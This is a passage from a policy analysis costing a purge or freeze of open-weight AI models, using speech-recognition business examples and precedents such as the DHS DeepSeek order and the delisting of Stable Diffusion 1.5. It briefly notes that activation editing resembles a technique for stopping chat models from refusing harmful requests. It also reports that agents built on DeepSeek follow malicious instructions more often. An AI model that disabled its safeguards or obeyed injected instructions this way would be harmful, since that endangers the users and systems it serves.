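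Its present costs are low. In tests by *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of speech recognition systems, Whisper Large v3 transcribed 146 hours of audio in one hour of computing. At that speed the work would take about 3,400 processor-hours a year. But recordings arrive unevenly, so the processors are sometimes idle. If they do useful work a quarter of the time, the company has to rent them for 13,700 hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median price of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for processors of a suitable generation, which makes about $22,000 a year.

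Slower hardware would make the work more expensive, even at a lower rent. *From Speech to Subtitles* (2025) tested two versions of Whisper on Italian television programmes, using an old processor that rents for $0.64 an hour. The standard version ran at 4.9 times the speed of speech. At that speed, with the processors again busy a quarter of the time, the work would cost this company $263,000 a year. WhisperX, a faster program built around the same model, ran at 14 times the speed of speech, which would lower the cost to $91,000.

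Somebody also has to look after the servers. If an engineer who costs $200,000 a year spends a fifth of their time on this, the total with the faster processors rises by $40,000 to $62,000.

The hosted price varies widely by supplier. The table uses prices and error rates from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which tests these services independently.

| Service | Price per hour of audio | Cost of 500,000 hours | Words wrong | Lawful after the purge? |
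|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large v3, hosted by fal.ai | $0.07 | $34,500 | 4.1% | No |
| Parakeet v3, hosted by Together AI | $0.09 | $45,000 | 4.5% | No |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | $0.10 | $50,000 | 2.0% | Yes |
| OpenAI GPT Transcribe | $0.27 | $135,000 | 3.3% | Yes |
| Amazon Transcribe | $0.36 | $180,000 | 4.1% | Yes |
| Google Chirp 3 | $0.96 | $480,000 | 4.3% | Yes |

The most expensive service in the table is slightly less accurate than Whisper, and the cheapest lawful one makes about half as many mistakes. Price is therefore a poor guide to the difference in accuracy that the company's customers would notice.

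GPT Transcribe is a reasonable middle case, which OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe* page lists at $0.0045 a minute. It raises running costs by $73,000 a year, or $219,000 over three years. Suppose an engineer's day costs $1,000. Finding every copy of Whisper, including backups, takes 5 days ($5,000), and choosing, testing and connecting the new service takes 40 days ($40,000). The company uses Whisper as OpenAI published it, so there is no fine-tuning to repeat, and its work needs no certificate. It charges customers $1 an hour and loses two weeks' sales, about $19,000. It would have changed models once in the three years anyway, so the $40,000 for changing services is subtracted. The total is $243,000, or 16 cents for each hour transcribed.

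Nine-tenths of that is the difference in running cost, so the total depends mostly on the supplier. With Google's Chirp 3, the three-year total would be about $1.3 million. At Microsoft's price, the company would save $12,000 because it would no longer need anyone to look after the servers. But Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) describes that price as a limited-time offer until the end of the year. SpaceXAI charges the same for its transcription model.

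Captions for live speech would cost more. OpenAI estimates $0.017 a minute for live transcription, which comes to $510,000 a year for the same amount of audio.

Cloudflare's *whisper* page lists a hosted version of the model at less than 3 cents an hour, or about $13,600 a year, which is less than the example's hardware bill alone. The company may therefore have reasons other than price for running its own servers. For example, it may have promised its customers that recordings would never leave its machines. Hosted services would then not be real substitutes, and the cost of the recall would include any business the company lost by breaking that promise.

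### 100,000 offline devices

The second company has sold 100,000 pocket translators that work without a connection. Each contains a small open-weight speech model that the company fine-tuned to handle street noise. Under a purge, the company must remove the model from every device, and it finds a closed substitute it can license for $2 a device.

The engineering costs $300,000, however the new model reaches the owners. At $1,000 a day, that pays for 20 days of finding out which versions of the product contain the model, 200 days of choosing a substitute, fitting it to the chip and testing it, and 80 days of repeating the fine-tuning. The company would not otherwise have changed the model, so the full amount is a cost of the recall.

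If owners can connect the device to a phone or a home network, the company can send the new model as a software update. *Assessing Latency in ASR Systems* (2024) lists Whisper's "base" version at 142 megabytes. Sending a file that size to 100,000 devices would cost about $1,200 at 8 cents a gigabyte. Sending the largest version, at 2.9 gigabytes, would cost about $25,000. Helping owners would cost more, adding $50,000 if one in twenty contacts the company and each contact costs $10.

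If the devices cannot be updated at home, owners have to post them back. At $20 for postage both ways and $15 for handling, 100,000 returns cost $3.5 million. Each owner also goes two weeks without a translator. A $200 device that lasts two years is worth about $2 a week, so the lost use comes to another $400,000.

| | Transcription service, over three years | Devices updated at home | Devices posted back |
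|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the model | $5,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Choosing and testing a substitute | $40,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Repeating the fine-tuning | none | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Certification | none | none | none |
| Installation and support | included in testing | $51,000 | $3,500,000 |
| Extra running cost or licences | $219,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Lost service | $19,000 | none | $400,000 |
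| Spending planned anyway | −$40,000 | none | none |
| Total | $243,000 | $551,000 | $4,400,000 |

An update costs about $5.50 per device and a return costs $44, so every 10,000 devices that have to be returned instead of updated add about $385,000 to the bill. The total would rise much further if no lawful model fitted the hardware. Whisper's base version needs roughly 390 megabytes of memory while it runs. If the substitute needs twice that and the chip does not have it, an update cannot help. Building 100,000 new devices at $80 each would add $8 million.

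These totals assume that every owner takes part, and most would not. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that only about 6 percent of recalled products already in consumers' hands were returned, repaired or otherwise dealt with. At that rate, the company would handle 6,000 returns and spend about $550,000, roughly what the update would cost. The other 94,000 devices would keep running the recalled model, so a low total may mean that the recall has failed.

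### Fewer substitutes, higher costs

Both examples assume that a lawful substitute exists at something like today's price. How safe that is depends on the scope of the recall.

If the purge covered only OpenAI's models, the transcription service could keep its servers and install Nvidia's Parakeet. Nvidia's own comparison, *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025), reports that Parakeet has an error rate of 6.3 percent on English test sets, against 7.4 for Whisper Large v3, and runs about 23 times as fast. With no increase in running costs, the company's total would fall from $243,000 to about $24,000. The switch works only if Parakeet supports the customers' languages, since it handles 25 European languages, while Whisper handles 99 from around the world.

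The narrower proposals that American officials discussed in 2026 targeted Chinese developers and would leave many such options. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) names Mistral, Nvidia, Google and the Allen Institute among the developers whose open models would probably stay available under this kind of approach.

But losing even one supplier's models can leave gaps. Verint listed four regions outside the United States where it needed a model, and in two of them Qwen3-32B was the only one of its five finalists available. Without Qwen, Verint would have had to reconsider a model it had rejected, such as Google's Gemma, which is also open-weight. Gemma had scored about as well as the old Claude model, but the team dropped it because it could not be confident of an improvement. A recall of all capable open-weight models would have removed Gemma too, and Verint would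 have had to pay for dedicated hosting, send customers' data to another region or stop offering the product in those two regions.

The cost jumps again when no automatic substitute is left. If a recall of all general-purpose models also covered tools that only transcribe, the transcription service would need people to type the transcripts. If an hour of speech takes five hours to type and typists cost $20 an hour, transcribing 500,000 hours of audio a year would cost $50 million. A company with annual sales of $500,000 would close rather than pay that. The loss would then be its profits, the cost of winding it up, and whatever the transcripts were worth to customers beyond the price they paid. For some customers, such as deaf viewers, that extra value could be far more than a dollar per hour of audio.

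A wide recall would also raise prices. One company moving to GPT Transcribe has no effect on what OpenAI charges, but if every user of open speech models moved in the same few months, the remaining providers would be short of capacity and have fewer competitors. Multiplying the cost for one product by the number of products would therefore underestimate the total.

### Estimates for the whole economy

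Two widely quoted studies estimate the value of open technology across the economy, and people arguing about a recall could easily cite either one.

The first is Nagle and Yue's paper on open models, known mainly for its estimate that users could save $24.8 billion a year by switching from closed models to open ones. For each closed model used on OpenRouter between June and August 2025, they checked whether an open model was both cheaper and better on a standard test. Where one was, they calculated what users would have saved by switching. The savings ranged from 57 to 80 percent of OpenRouter's total revenue, depending on how they chose the open model, with a median of about 71 percent. They applied the median to the market for language models sold to developers, which they projected to be $35.1 billion from a Menlo Ventures survey. MIT Sloan rounds the result to $25 billion in its summary.

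This is money that users of closed models could have saved but didn't. A recall of open models would not cost them this money, but it would remove their chance of saving it later. Nagle and Yue also made the opposite calculation, which is much less well known but closer to a recall. If open models had not existed and their users had moved to the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality, spending would have risen by 1.0 to 3.5 percent, or between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year across the whole market.

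The smaller estimate still leaves out most of what a recall would cost. It covers only the difference in running cost, not testing, retraining, certification or lost service. It excludes models that are self-hosted, fine-tuned or used to produce images, so it covers neither of the examples above. It also holds closed models' prices constant, although the same paper argues that competition from open models probably keeps those prices down.

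The data are also from a period when open models handled only about a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens. More recently, their share was around 70 percent. The loss to users would presumably be greater now, but multiplying the old estimate by three or four would be wrong because prices and the size of the market have also changed.

Many users in the paper stayed with their model when they could have had a better one for less money. Nagle and Yue suggest that moving a working product may be expensive, but also that buyers may trust familiar brands, worry about security or not know what else is available. Their data cannot separate these explanations. If the main reason is the expense of moving, a recall would impose the same expense on everyone who uses an open model, but if it is habit or ignorance, a forced move might cost much less than users fear.

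The second study, a 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, covers open-source software but not AI models. The researchers used data on the open-source code in companies' products and on the code that runs their websites. According to The Decoder's *Study*, they estimated that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to rewrite every package it used, the cost would be $8.8 trillion. Companies worldwide spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so the researchers concluded that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much without open source.

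Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that no company would respond in this way. If free software disappeared, somebody would write a replacement and sell it to everyone else. The working paper that Whitacre criticizes includes a version of that calculation in an appendix, which gives $177 million. The same researchers' other figure, for the same packages, is almost 50,000 times larger. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on what companies are assumed to do if the software disappears. Whitacre worked for a software company at the time, but the objection is strong and rests on the paper's own numbers.

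The same is true of a recall, which none of the paper's scenarios describes. In all of them, somebody is allowed to recreate what was lost, whereas a recall would forbid people to rebuild the model. The paper also doesn't consider existing substitutes, such as the transcription services that Microsoft and OpenAI sell.

A proper estimate would require knowing how many products of each kind use the recalled model, which substitutes would still be legal for each, and what those substitutes would cost after everyone had switched. The number of products is unknown, and the prices would not be known until after the recall. Governments have budgeted too little even when they knew what they were removing. For example, the original fund for American carriers to replace Huawei equipment covered less than half of the cost.

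## What would be lost if existing models could stay in use but not be changed?

Nothing would stop working on the day a freeze took effect. The transcription service would still turn recordings into text, and a Home Assistant owner could still control the lights by voice. But the model would gradually lose value because its weights could not be updated as the world changed.

### Adaptation and repair

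Fine-tuning for new languages would stop at once. In *BuzzASR*, Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the largest version of Whisper, a speech recognition model, separately for 102 languages, using at most 100 hours of recordings for each and sometimes only about 10. The fine-tuned models outperformed the original in 77 languages, and the median character error rate fell from 15.5 to 7.6 percent. In ten languages, errors fell to less than a sixth of the original rate, with the largest reductions in Amharic, Maltese and Sorani Kurdish. At least 1,000 languages have 10 hours or more of transcribed recordings, so most of this work remains undone. If a freeze covered Whisper, people who already had the Amharic version could keep using it, but nobody could make a version for another language.

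A freeze could also cover models that look unrelated. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) points out that Nvidia trained Parakeet on recordings that Whisper had helped to transcribe. If the rule treats a model trained on another model's output as a derivative, Nvidia could not update Parakeet either. A purge with the same definition would remove Parakeet, which the transcription service could otherwise adopt as a substitute.

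Known faults would also remain. Zolkepli ran Whisper on 42 clips of background noise with no speech, and it produced words for 61.9 percent of them. Fine-tuning cut that to 2.4 percent and improved the model's recognition of short spoken phrases. Under a freeze, companies could not repeat this training or install a corrected version.

Companies could still work around some faults in a speech recognition model. The simplest way is to put a speech detector in front of the model so that silent passages never reach it. A company can also correct the text afterwards with a separate program, as *Tag and correct* (2024) proposes for speech services whose models the customer cannot alter. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) removes a pattern from the model's activations as it runs, without changing the weights. This lowered the average rate of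 invented text from 31.3 to 2.4 percent.

Regulators would have to decide whether that third method counts as modification. The method closely resembles the technique that Arditi and colleagues used to stop chat models refusing harmful requests. A rule that allowed the repair might therefore let people disable safeguards in the same way.

### How quickly models age

Models age faster on some tasks than on others. In *Time Waits for No One!*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on examples from different years and tested each version on the same later examples. Over five years, the score fell by as much as 40 points out of 100 for guessing a politician's party from a tweet, but by about 1 point for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. Fine-tuning on recent examples helped much more than further training on recent text in general, but a freeze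 would forbid both.

*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) similarly found that, on Twitter posts, models got worse over time at recognising names and detecting hate speech, but not significantly worse at identifying topics or sentiment. A shop that uses a model to sort complaints from compliments could therefore probably leave it unchanged for five years without noticing much difference. Even with names, performance can decline slowly if the names are already familiar. *TempEL* (2023) tested models that match names in a text to the right encyclopedia page. On text from 2022, a model trained on 2013 data put the right page among its first 64 candidates in 68.2 percent of cases, against 69.5 percent for one trained on 2022 data. This comparison covers only people and things that already had pages in 2013.

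A model's knowledge of programming goes out of date faster than its knowledge of mathematics. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on web pages month by month from 2013 to 2024 and measured how well each version predicted text from later periods. The versions were on average about 15 percent worse than a model trained on the whole period at predicting answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, but only about 1 percent worse on answers about mathematics. These figures are for perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and do not translate directly into wrong answers.

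Models predict news events less accurately as the events become more recent. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, wrote more than 31,000 questions from articles published between 2020 and 2024 and asked models to predict the outcomes. Average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7 percent to 50.7 percent, about the same as tossing a coin. The accuracy of the open-weight Qwen-2-7B fell from 62.4 to 53.0 percent. But the models may have read about the earlier events in training and had to guess the later ones, so the test measures the loss of hindsight as well as ageing.

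The decline can also begin before training ends. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy was steadily lower for newer medical guidelines, with no sharp drop at the end of training. This is likely because fewer texts had discussed the newest guidelines by then. A model may therefore already be somewhat out of date when a freeze begins.

Some of these measurements depend on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models with questions based on scientific papers from a 26-month period. When a language model wrote the questions, performance did not decline on papers from after the models' training ended, but it did decline on fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers.

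### Ordinary speech and current law

Transcription models probably go out of date more slowly than models that give legal advice, because people keep most of their vocabulary while laws change. The evidence supports this, although most of the speech studies cover short periods.

In *ILASR*, Chennupati, Rao and colleagues (2022) took speech models that Amazon had trained on recordings up to the end of 2020 and updated them with six months of newer recordings. The number of word errors fell by about 3 percent overall, and by 20 percent on recordings with words and phrases that had become at least five times more common. Extra training data usually helps whatever its date, so the recency of the recordings probably explains only part of either gain. In *Optimal size, freshness and time-frame for voice search vocabulary*, Kamvar and Chelba (2012) built a vocabulary from one week of Google searches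 and found no consistent rise in unknown words over the next 14 weeks.

Whisper, which is four years old, provides informal evidence over a longer period. Zolkepli reports that its large-v3 version still gets about 4.6 million downloads a month. Software makes many of those requests, but companies are unlikely to keep a model in production if it can no longer recognize their customers' speech.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on 115 legal questions about German provisions that had changed after the models' training ended. For example, since January 2025 a tenant can object to an eviction notice by email, whereas the old rule required a signed letter. Without access to the current law, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24 percent. Neither gave fully correct reasoning for any question. The test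 is harsh because every question concerns a changed rule, while most provisions stay the same from one year to the next. The fairest comparison is with Amazon's recordings of newly common words, and speech recognition declined much less there too.

New names are the main exception for speech. A freeze would hurt the dictation company, whose doctors need the names of new drugs, more than a broadcaster that captions radio plays. It would also forbid the remedy that Google researchers describe in *The Gift of Feedback* (Zhou, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2023), in which a speech model learns new terms from phone users' corrections.

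For ordinary speech, users might lose more through missed progress than through ageing. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) ran recordings of people who stutter through archived versions of Apple's speech recogniser. The spring 2022 version made 32.5 percent fewer word errors than the autumn 2017 version. If Apple had frozen the 2017 version, it would have served these users as well as before, but they would have missed that improvement.

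### Current documents for an old model

Retrieval can make up for much of the lost knowledge. A search tool finds the passages in a store of documents that are most relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. Retrieval does not change the weights, so a freeze would normally allow it.

Prior and colleagues built a database of German statutes that recorded the dates when each version was in force. Their tool took the date of the events from the question and searched only the law that applied then. The share of correct outcomes on the amended provisions rose to between 83 and 87 percent, although the reasoning was fully correct only about half the time. With ordinary web search, ChatGPT reached 47 percent and Claude 63 percent.

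Retrieval helps weaker models less. On a separate set of questions, where an older version of the law applied, retrieval raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 35 percent to around 80 percent. The score of DeepSeek-V3.2, the only open-weight model in the study, rose from 37 percent to between 44 and 50 percent. If open-weight models were frozen, users could still give them current documents, but the models would not get better at reasoning about them.

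Somebody also has to keep the documents current. Dai and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with an outdated archive of news articles than with none. When they supplied the article that contained the answer, accuracy came close to 90 percent, but most models still did slightly worse on newer articles. The researchers suggest that the models' understanding of language had also become outdated.

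Users may not notice when a model's answer is out of date. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) found that six open-weight models gave outdated answers as confidently as correct ones. A simple classifier that read the models' activations could usually identify which facts had changed since training, so a company could use it to start a search only when necessary. This check would be most useful for small models, since *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that they know less about events tied to specific dates and are less likely to decline questions about events after their training.

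Speech software has its own form of retrieval, in which the user supplies a list of expected words. *How to Recognize New Words* (Huber and Waibel, 2026) tested this on corporate earnings calls. The open-weight Qwen3-ASR got 21.6 percent of rare words wrong without the right words in its prompt and 11.3 percent wrong with them. Adding 250 irrelevant words raised the error rate to 15.7 percent. Two adapted versions of Whisper handled long lists better, but they relied on extra components trained by the researchers, which a freeze might forbid. If the dictation company had installed a model like Qwen3-ASR before the freeze, it could probably give the model a short list of new drugs for each specialty.

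### New chips and operating systems

Retrieval does not help when the hardware running a model wears out. A new server can usually load the old weights unchanged, so replacing a server depends more on the rule on new deployment than on the technology. Replacing a phone is harder because developers often have to convert a model for each type of AI chip, which a freeze would probably forbid.

A freeze could also prevent users from converting models to new file formats. In August 2023, llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, adopted the GGUF format and stopped reading its earlier one, so users had to convert their files or keep an old version of the program. A freeze could sensibly allow conversions that leave every weight the same. Without that exception, users would have to keep old software on old operating systems. This is tolerable on a disconnected machine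 but risky on one that is online and no longer gets security updates.

### Purge and freeze over five years

Suppose either measure covers every open-weight speech model. For the transcription service that uses Whisper for 500,000 hours of audio a year, a purge would cost $64,000 at the start, including finding its copies, moving to GPT Transcribe and lost sales. The company would then pay $73,000 a year more than it does now. These figures exclude the $40,000 it would otherwise have spent on a new model, because it saves that amount under both measures.

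A freeze costs nothing at first, but the company's transcripts fall behind those of its competitors. Suppose it therefore loses 6 percent of its $500,000 in sales in the first year, 12 percent in the second, and so on. The 6 percent is an assumption, but the steady rise is consistent with *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023), which found that language models' performance declines by roughly the same amount each year. The table shows the running totals.

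| End of year | Purge | Freeze, company keeps Whisper | Freeze, company leaves after year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $137,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 | $210,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 3 | $283,000 | $180,000 | $203,000 |
| 4 | $356,000 | $300,000 | $276,000 |
| 5 | $429,000 | $450,000 | $349,000 |

From the third year, the freeze costs more per year than the purge, $90,000 against $73,000. Its total cost passes the purge's in the fifth year, or in the fourth if the company also had to spend $60,000 that year to keep suitable machines running. The timing depends heavily on the assumed loss of sales. At 10 percent a year, the freeze becomes more expensive in the third year, and at 2 percent, only in the fifteenth.

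But a freeze does not oblige the company to keep Whisper. In the last column, it moves to GPT Transcribe after two years and wins back its customers. It can run both services during the move, so it loses no sales and pays only the $40,000 for choosing and testing. This is the cheapest of the three outcomes. The freeze costs this company more than a purge only if it keeps Whisper too long. Many companies might do that, since developers often replaced a retired model only after its provider had switched it off, and a freeze would not set any deadline.

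The dictation company would be unable to install its product for new customers, so it would have to build them a replacement in the first year while supporting the old product for existing customers. From the start, a freeze could cost such a business as much as a purge.

### Existing users and newcomers

A freeze favours whoever already has a copy in use. Whisper costs the transcription service about 12 cents per hour of audio, including the engineer's time. A competitor that started after the freeze would pay 27 cents for GPT Transcribe. At Microsoft's promotional price of 10 cents, the newcomer would pay less than the established service. An established supplier would keep its advantage longer where customers insist that recordings stay on their own premises. It could keep doing this with an open-weight model, while a newcomer would have to find a closed model it could install there.

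Much would depend on whether the right to keep using a model belonged to a company or was tied to a particular machine. If the right passed to the buyer when a company was sold, a newcomer could buy a struggling business to get its copy of Qwen. Scarce permits can become very valuable. New York taxi medallions, for example, sold for more than $1 million each at their peak. If the right was tied to a machine, the company would lose its advantage when the machine broke.

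Hosting companies could gain the most. If signing up another customer did not count as new deployment, a host such as Fireworks could keep selling access to frozen models without facing new competitors. New customers would still get the models, but probably at higher prices than in an open market.

Anyone could secure the right to keep using a model by installing it before the deadline. A government that announced a freeze months ahead would therefore encourage companies to deploy models they did not yet need, and more copies might be running when the freeze began than if it had given no notice.

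## What happened when AI models and other built-in technology were ordered out of use?

No government has recalled open-weight models as a class. Several have ordered the removal of one supplier's products from government systems, and in 2024 a company withdrew one of the most widely used open models from the main distribution site. These cases are recent and mostly small, so the best evidence on cost and compliance comes from older orders against certain telecoms equipment and antivirus software.

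### The DeepSeek order

On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order against DeepSeek in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 requires federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek and its affiliates out of all purchases, including approved product lists and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove the company's products from their systems immediately or ask for an exception.

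The order exempts national security systems, including those that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. It also does not bind private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). It therefore removes only one supplier's models, and only from federal civilian agencies.

Most of the risks DHS lists concern DeepSeek's own hosted service and phone app. The company's servers are in China, where the government can demand access to them, and officials might type sensitive material into a prompt. A copy of the weights on an agency's own server sends nothing to China. The only listed risk that clearly applies to such a copy is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". There is some evidence of vulnerabilities. In tests reported in September 2025, the US government's Center for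 AI Standards and Innovation found that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions when built on a DeepSeek model as when built on leading American models. This matters a good deal for an agent that reads incoming email and much less for a program that sorts old documents on a disconnected machine, but the order treats both alike.

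The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". On a narrow reading, this means products that run a DeepSeek model or send requests to one. It could also include a model that another company fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights or trained on DeepSeek's output. Taken literally, the phrase would even cover ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek to help write the code. No published account of the order mentions a definition that would settle this.

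Suppose the dictation company sells its software to a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which is a civilian agency. The summary feature runs on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Alibaba's weights. The hospital would have to remove it, but could keep a product that ran Alibaba's original model, because DeepSeek is the only developer the order names. If the dictation company had trained Qwen on output from DeepSeek's R1, whether the hospital had to remove it would depend on what "implementations" means.

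A standard clause in federal contracts, *52.204-30 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), sets out the company's own duties. A contractor must search SAM.gov, the government's procurement website, for new orders at least every three months. If it finds one that could affect its supplies, it must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has provided or used anything the order covers. If it has, it must report the product, the supplier and the contract to the agency within three business days. Within ten more business days, it must describe what it did to prevent the use and what it will do to prevent it in future. It must also include most of these duties in its subcontracts, but not the quarterly search.

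The ban applies to an existing contract only once the agency modifies the contract to include it, but the duty to report applies regardless. Under contracts that many agencies share, however, the contractor must promptly remove the product once the contracting officer gives notice. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), an analysis by lawyers at Covington, notes that agencies may also terminate a contract after a report, which gives companies a strong reason to stop using the product before they are required to.

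A reasonable inquiry covers only information the company already has and does not require an audit. The dictation company would have to report its summary feature, because its developers know where they got the file. A competitor that rented the same model under a hosting company's brand name might find nothing in its records and still comply, because the clause does not require the lineage tests that could identify the model. The word "use" is also unclear. After an earlier order under the same law, National Law Review wrote that contractors could only speculate about what it meant.

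### Three months before publication

The order lists 24 July 2026 as its original release date. DHS filed the notice 87 days later, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026), and it was published the next day. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates the homeland security secretary's letter earlier, to 26 June. The July date is more likely to be the order's actual date because it appears on the order itself, but on either date the order had been in force for months before suppliers could read it.

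An agency could apply for an exception within 60 days of the order's issuance if, for example, removal would stop it doing essential work. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. Johnson instead describes the rule as a requirement to apply 60 days in advance. Agencies presumably received the order directly, so the delay may have made little difference to them, but their suppliers could not have known to help them prepare a case. Contractors can request their own waivers when an agency adds the order to their contract, and the contracting officer decides whether to pursue the request.

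The only earlier public order under this law, which excluded the backup software company Acronis from intelligence work, had a similar gap. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) says it took effect on 11 July 2025 and was published on 18 September, ten weeks later. If the DeepSeek order also appeared on SAM.gov only when it was published, a contractor that made its quarterly search in early October might not learn of it until January.

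Both orders rest on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which set up a council of agencies to review suppliers and recommend removals. The homeland security secretary then decides for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for the military and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies. A supplier can challenge an order only in the federal appeals court in Washington. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that this court read the 2018 act broadly when it backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. DeepSeek would therefore probably find it hard to win there.

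Anthropic's case also shows how much the deadline can vary. In March 2026, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on the use of its models, the executive branch labelled the company a supply-chain risk. National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes a six-month phase-out of Claude. DeepSeek got no phase-out period, most likely because few agencies openly depended on it. Farrell's *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had banned it from government devices in 2025 and that the Navy had told its members not to use it.

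None of these accounts gives the cost of the DeepSeek removal or the number of copies agencies found. Both are probably low, since the order mostly extended bans several agencies had already adopted. DHS encouraged agencies to monitor their network traffic until they had finished removing DeepSeek. That would help them find the app, which contacts DeepSeek's servers, but not a model that runs locally, which produces no such traffic.

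### Two hosted models switched off worldwide

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with the Commerce Department's directive, which left customers no time to prepare. Anthropic was able to comply fully because it ran the servers. Fable came back a little under three weeks later.

Nobody has published a total for what this cost customers. The cost was probably modest for many of them, because they could switch to another of Anthropic's models, though applications that search documents or operate other tools would have needed more work. Customers also did not know how long the cut-off would last. A customer that spent a week adapting its product to another model may have finished shortly before Fable returned, and then had to decide whether to switch back.

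The cut-off strengthened the argument for open weights, especially abroad, where it added to fears of an American "kill switch". The evidence that businesses switched to open models because of it is weaker. Open-weight models' share on Vercel's routing service appeared to rise over the summer, but the June and August figures are not directly comparable, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in between. The cut-off may have persuaded some developers to add an open model to their options, but the available figures are not enough to separate its effect from that of cheaper and better models.

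The case is relevant to a recall of open weights mainly because it shows what happens to customers when a model disappears without warning. It provides little evidence about enforcement, because one company received a single directive and no customer had to delete anything.

### The delisting of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Two companies have tried to delist Stable Diffusion 1.5. The American company Runway, one of the model's developers, published the weights on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power, asked the site to take them down and then withdrew the request. In late August 2024 Runway deleted the model, along with the rest of its Hugging Face account.

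Runway gave no public reason. The model had drawn criticism since December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the collection of web images that supplied the model's training data. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing, where feasible, versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safeguards.

There was no deadline, and the deletion covered only Runway's own pages. Programs that downloaded the weights from those pages by name stopped with an error. Developers could fix them by changing one line, so each had little work to do, although some first had to find out why their software had failed. People using old tutorials and research code got the same error.

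An account unconnected with Runway soon put up a mirror of the deleted repository on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face changed the documentation of Diffusers, its software library for image models, to point to the mirror. In 2025 the mirror was downloaded more than a million times a month. Even allowing for automatic requests, this shows that the deletion did little to reduce access. Thousands of fine-tuned versions also stayed on Civitai, a site where artists share image models.

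The mirror was lawful because the model's licence lets anyone redistribute the weights. It also reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and says users should make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Runway had no technical means of restricting misuse, and it had not published a later version of this model.

This case most closely resembles a recall of open weights, but it was a weak attempt. Runway removed its own copy and did not pursue the others, and Hugging Face allowed the mirror to stay. A government could make the model much harder to find by ordering every distribution site to remove it.

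### The Pentagon's purchasing ban

The Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of the defence act for 2021, identifies companies that the Pentagon considers linked to the Chinese military. Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, is on the list but denies any such link. A later defence act has barred the Pentagon from signing new contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026. From 30 June 2027, it also bars the Pentagon from buying their goods or services through other suppliers.

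For software companies, the 2027 deadline matters most. Hardly any American contractor resells Alibaba-branded products, but a good many may sell products that contain a Qwen derivative. The law exempts components, meaning items that a supplier builds into a larger product. Its drafters probably had parts such as chips and batteries in mind, but a contractor could argue that a model inside a dictation program is a component too. The Pentagon could reply that the model provides most of what the customer is paying for. Until the Pentagon or a court settles this, careful contractors will probably avoid Qwen in anything they hope to sell to the military.

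The ban restricts what the department buys but does not require anyone to delete a model, so it is not a full recall. The purchasing rule would not apply to an officer who downloads Qwen for free, because the officer has bought nothing from Alibaba, but the military's separate rules on what may run on its networks would. The ban would probably have little effect on the Army's CamoGPT, because its models come from other developers.

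It is too early to measure cost or compliance. Contractors can plan ahead because the 2027 date is fixed, but some will find this difficult, since a supplier may have to ask several companies in turn before it learns whether a product contains Qwen.

### Huawei and ZTE equipment

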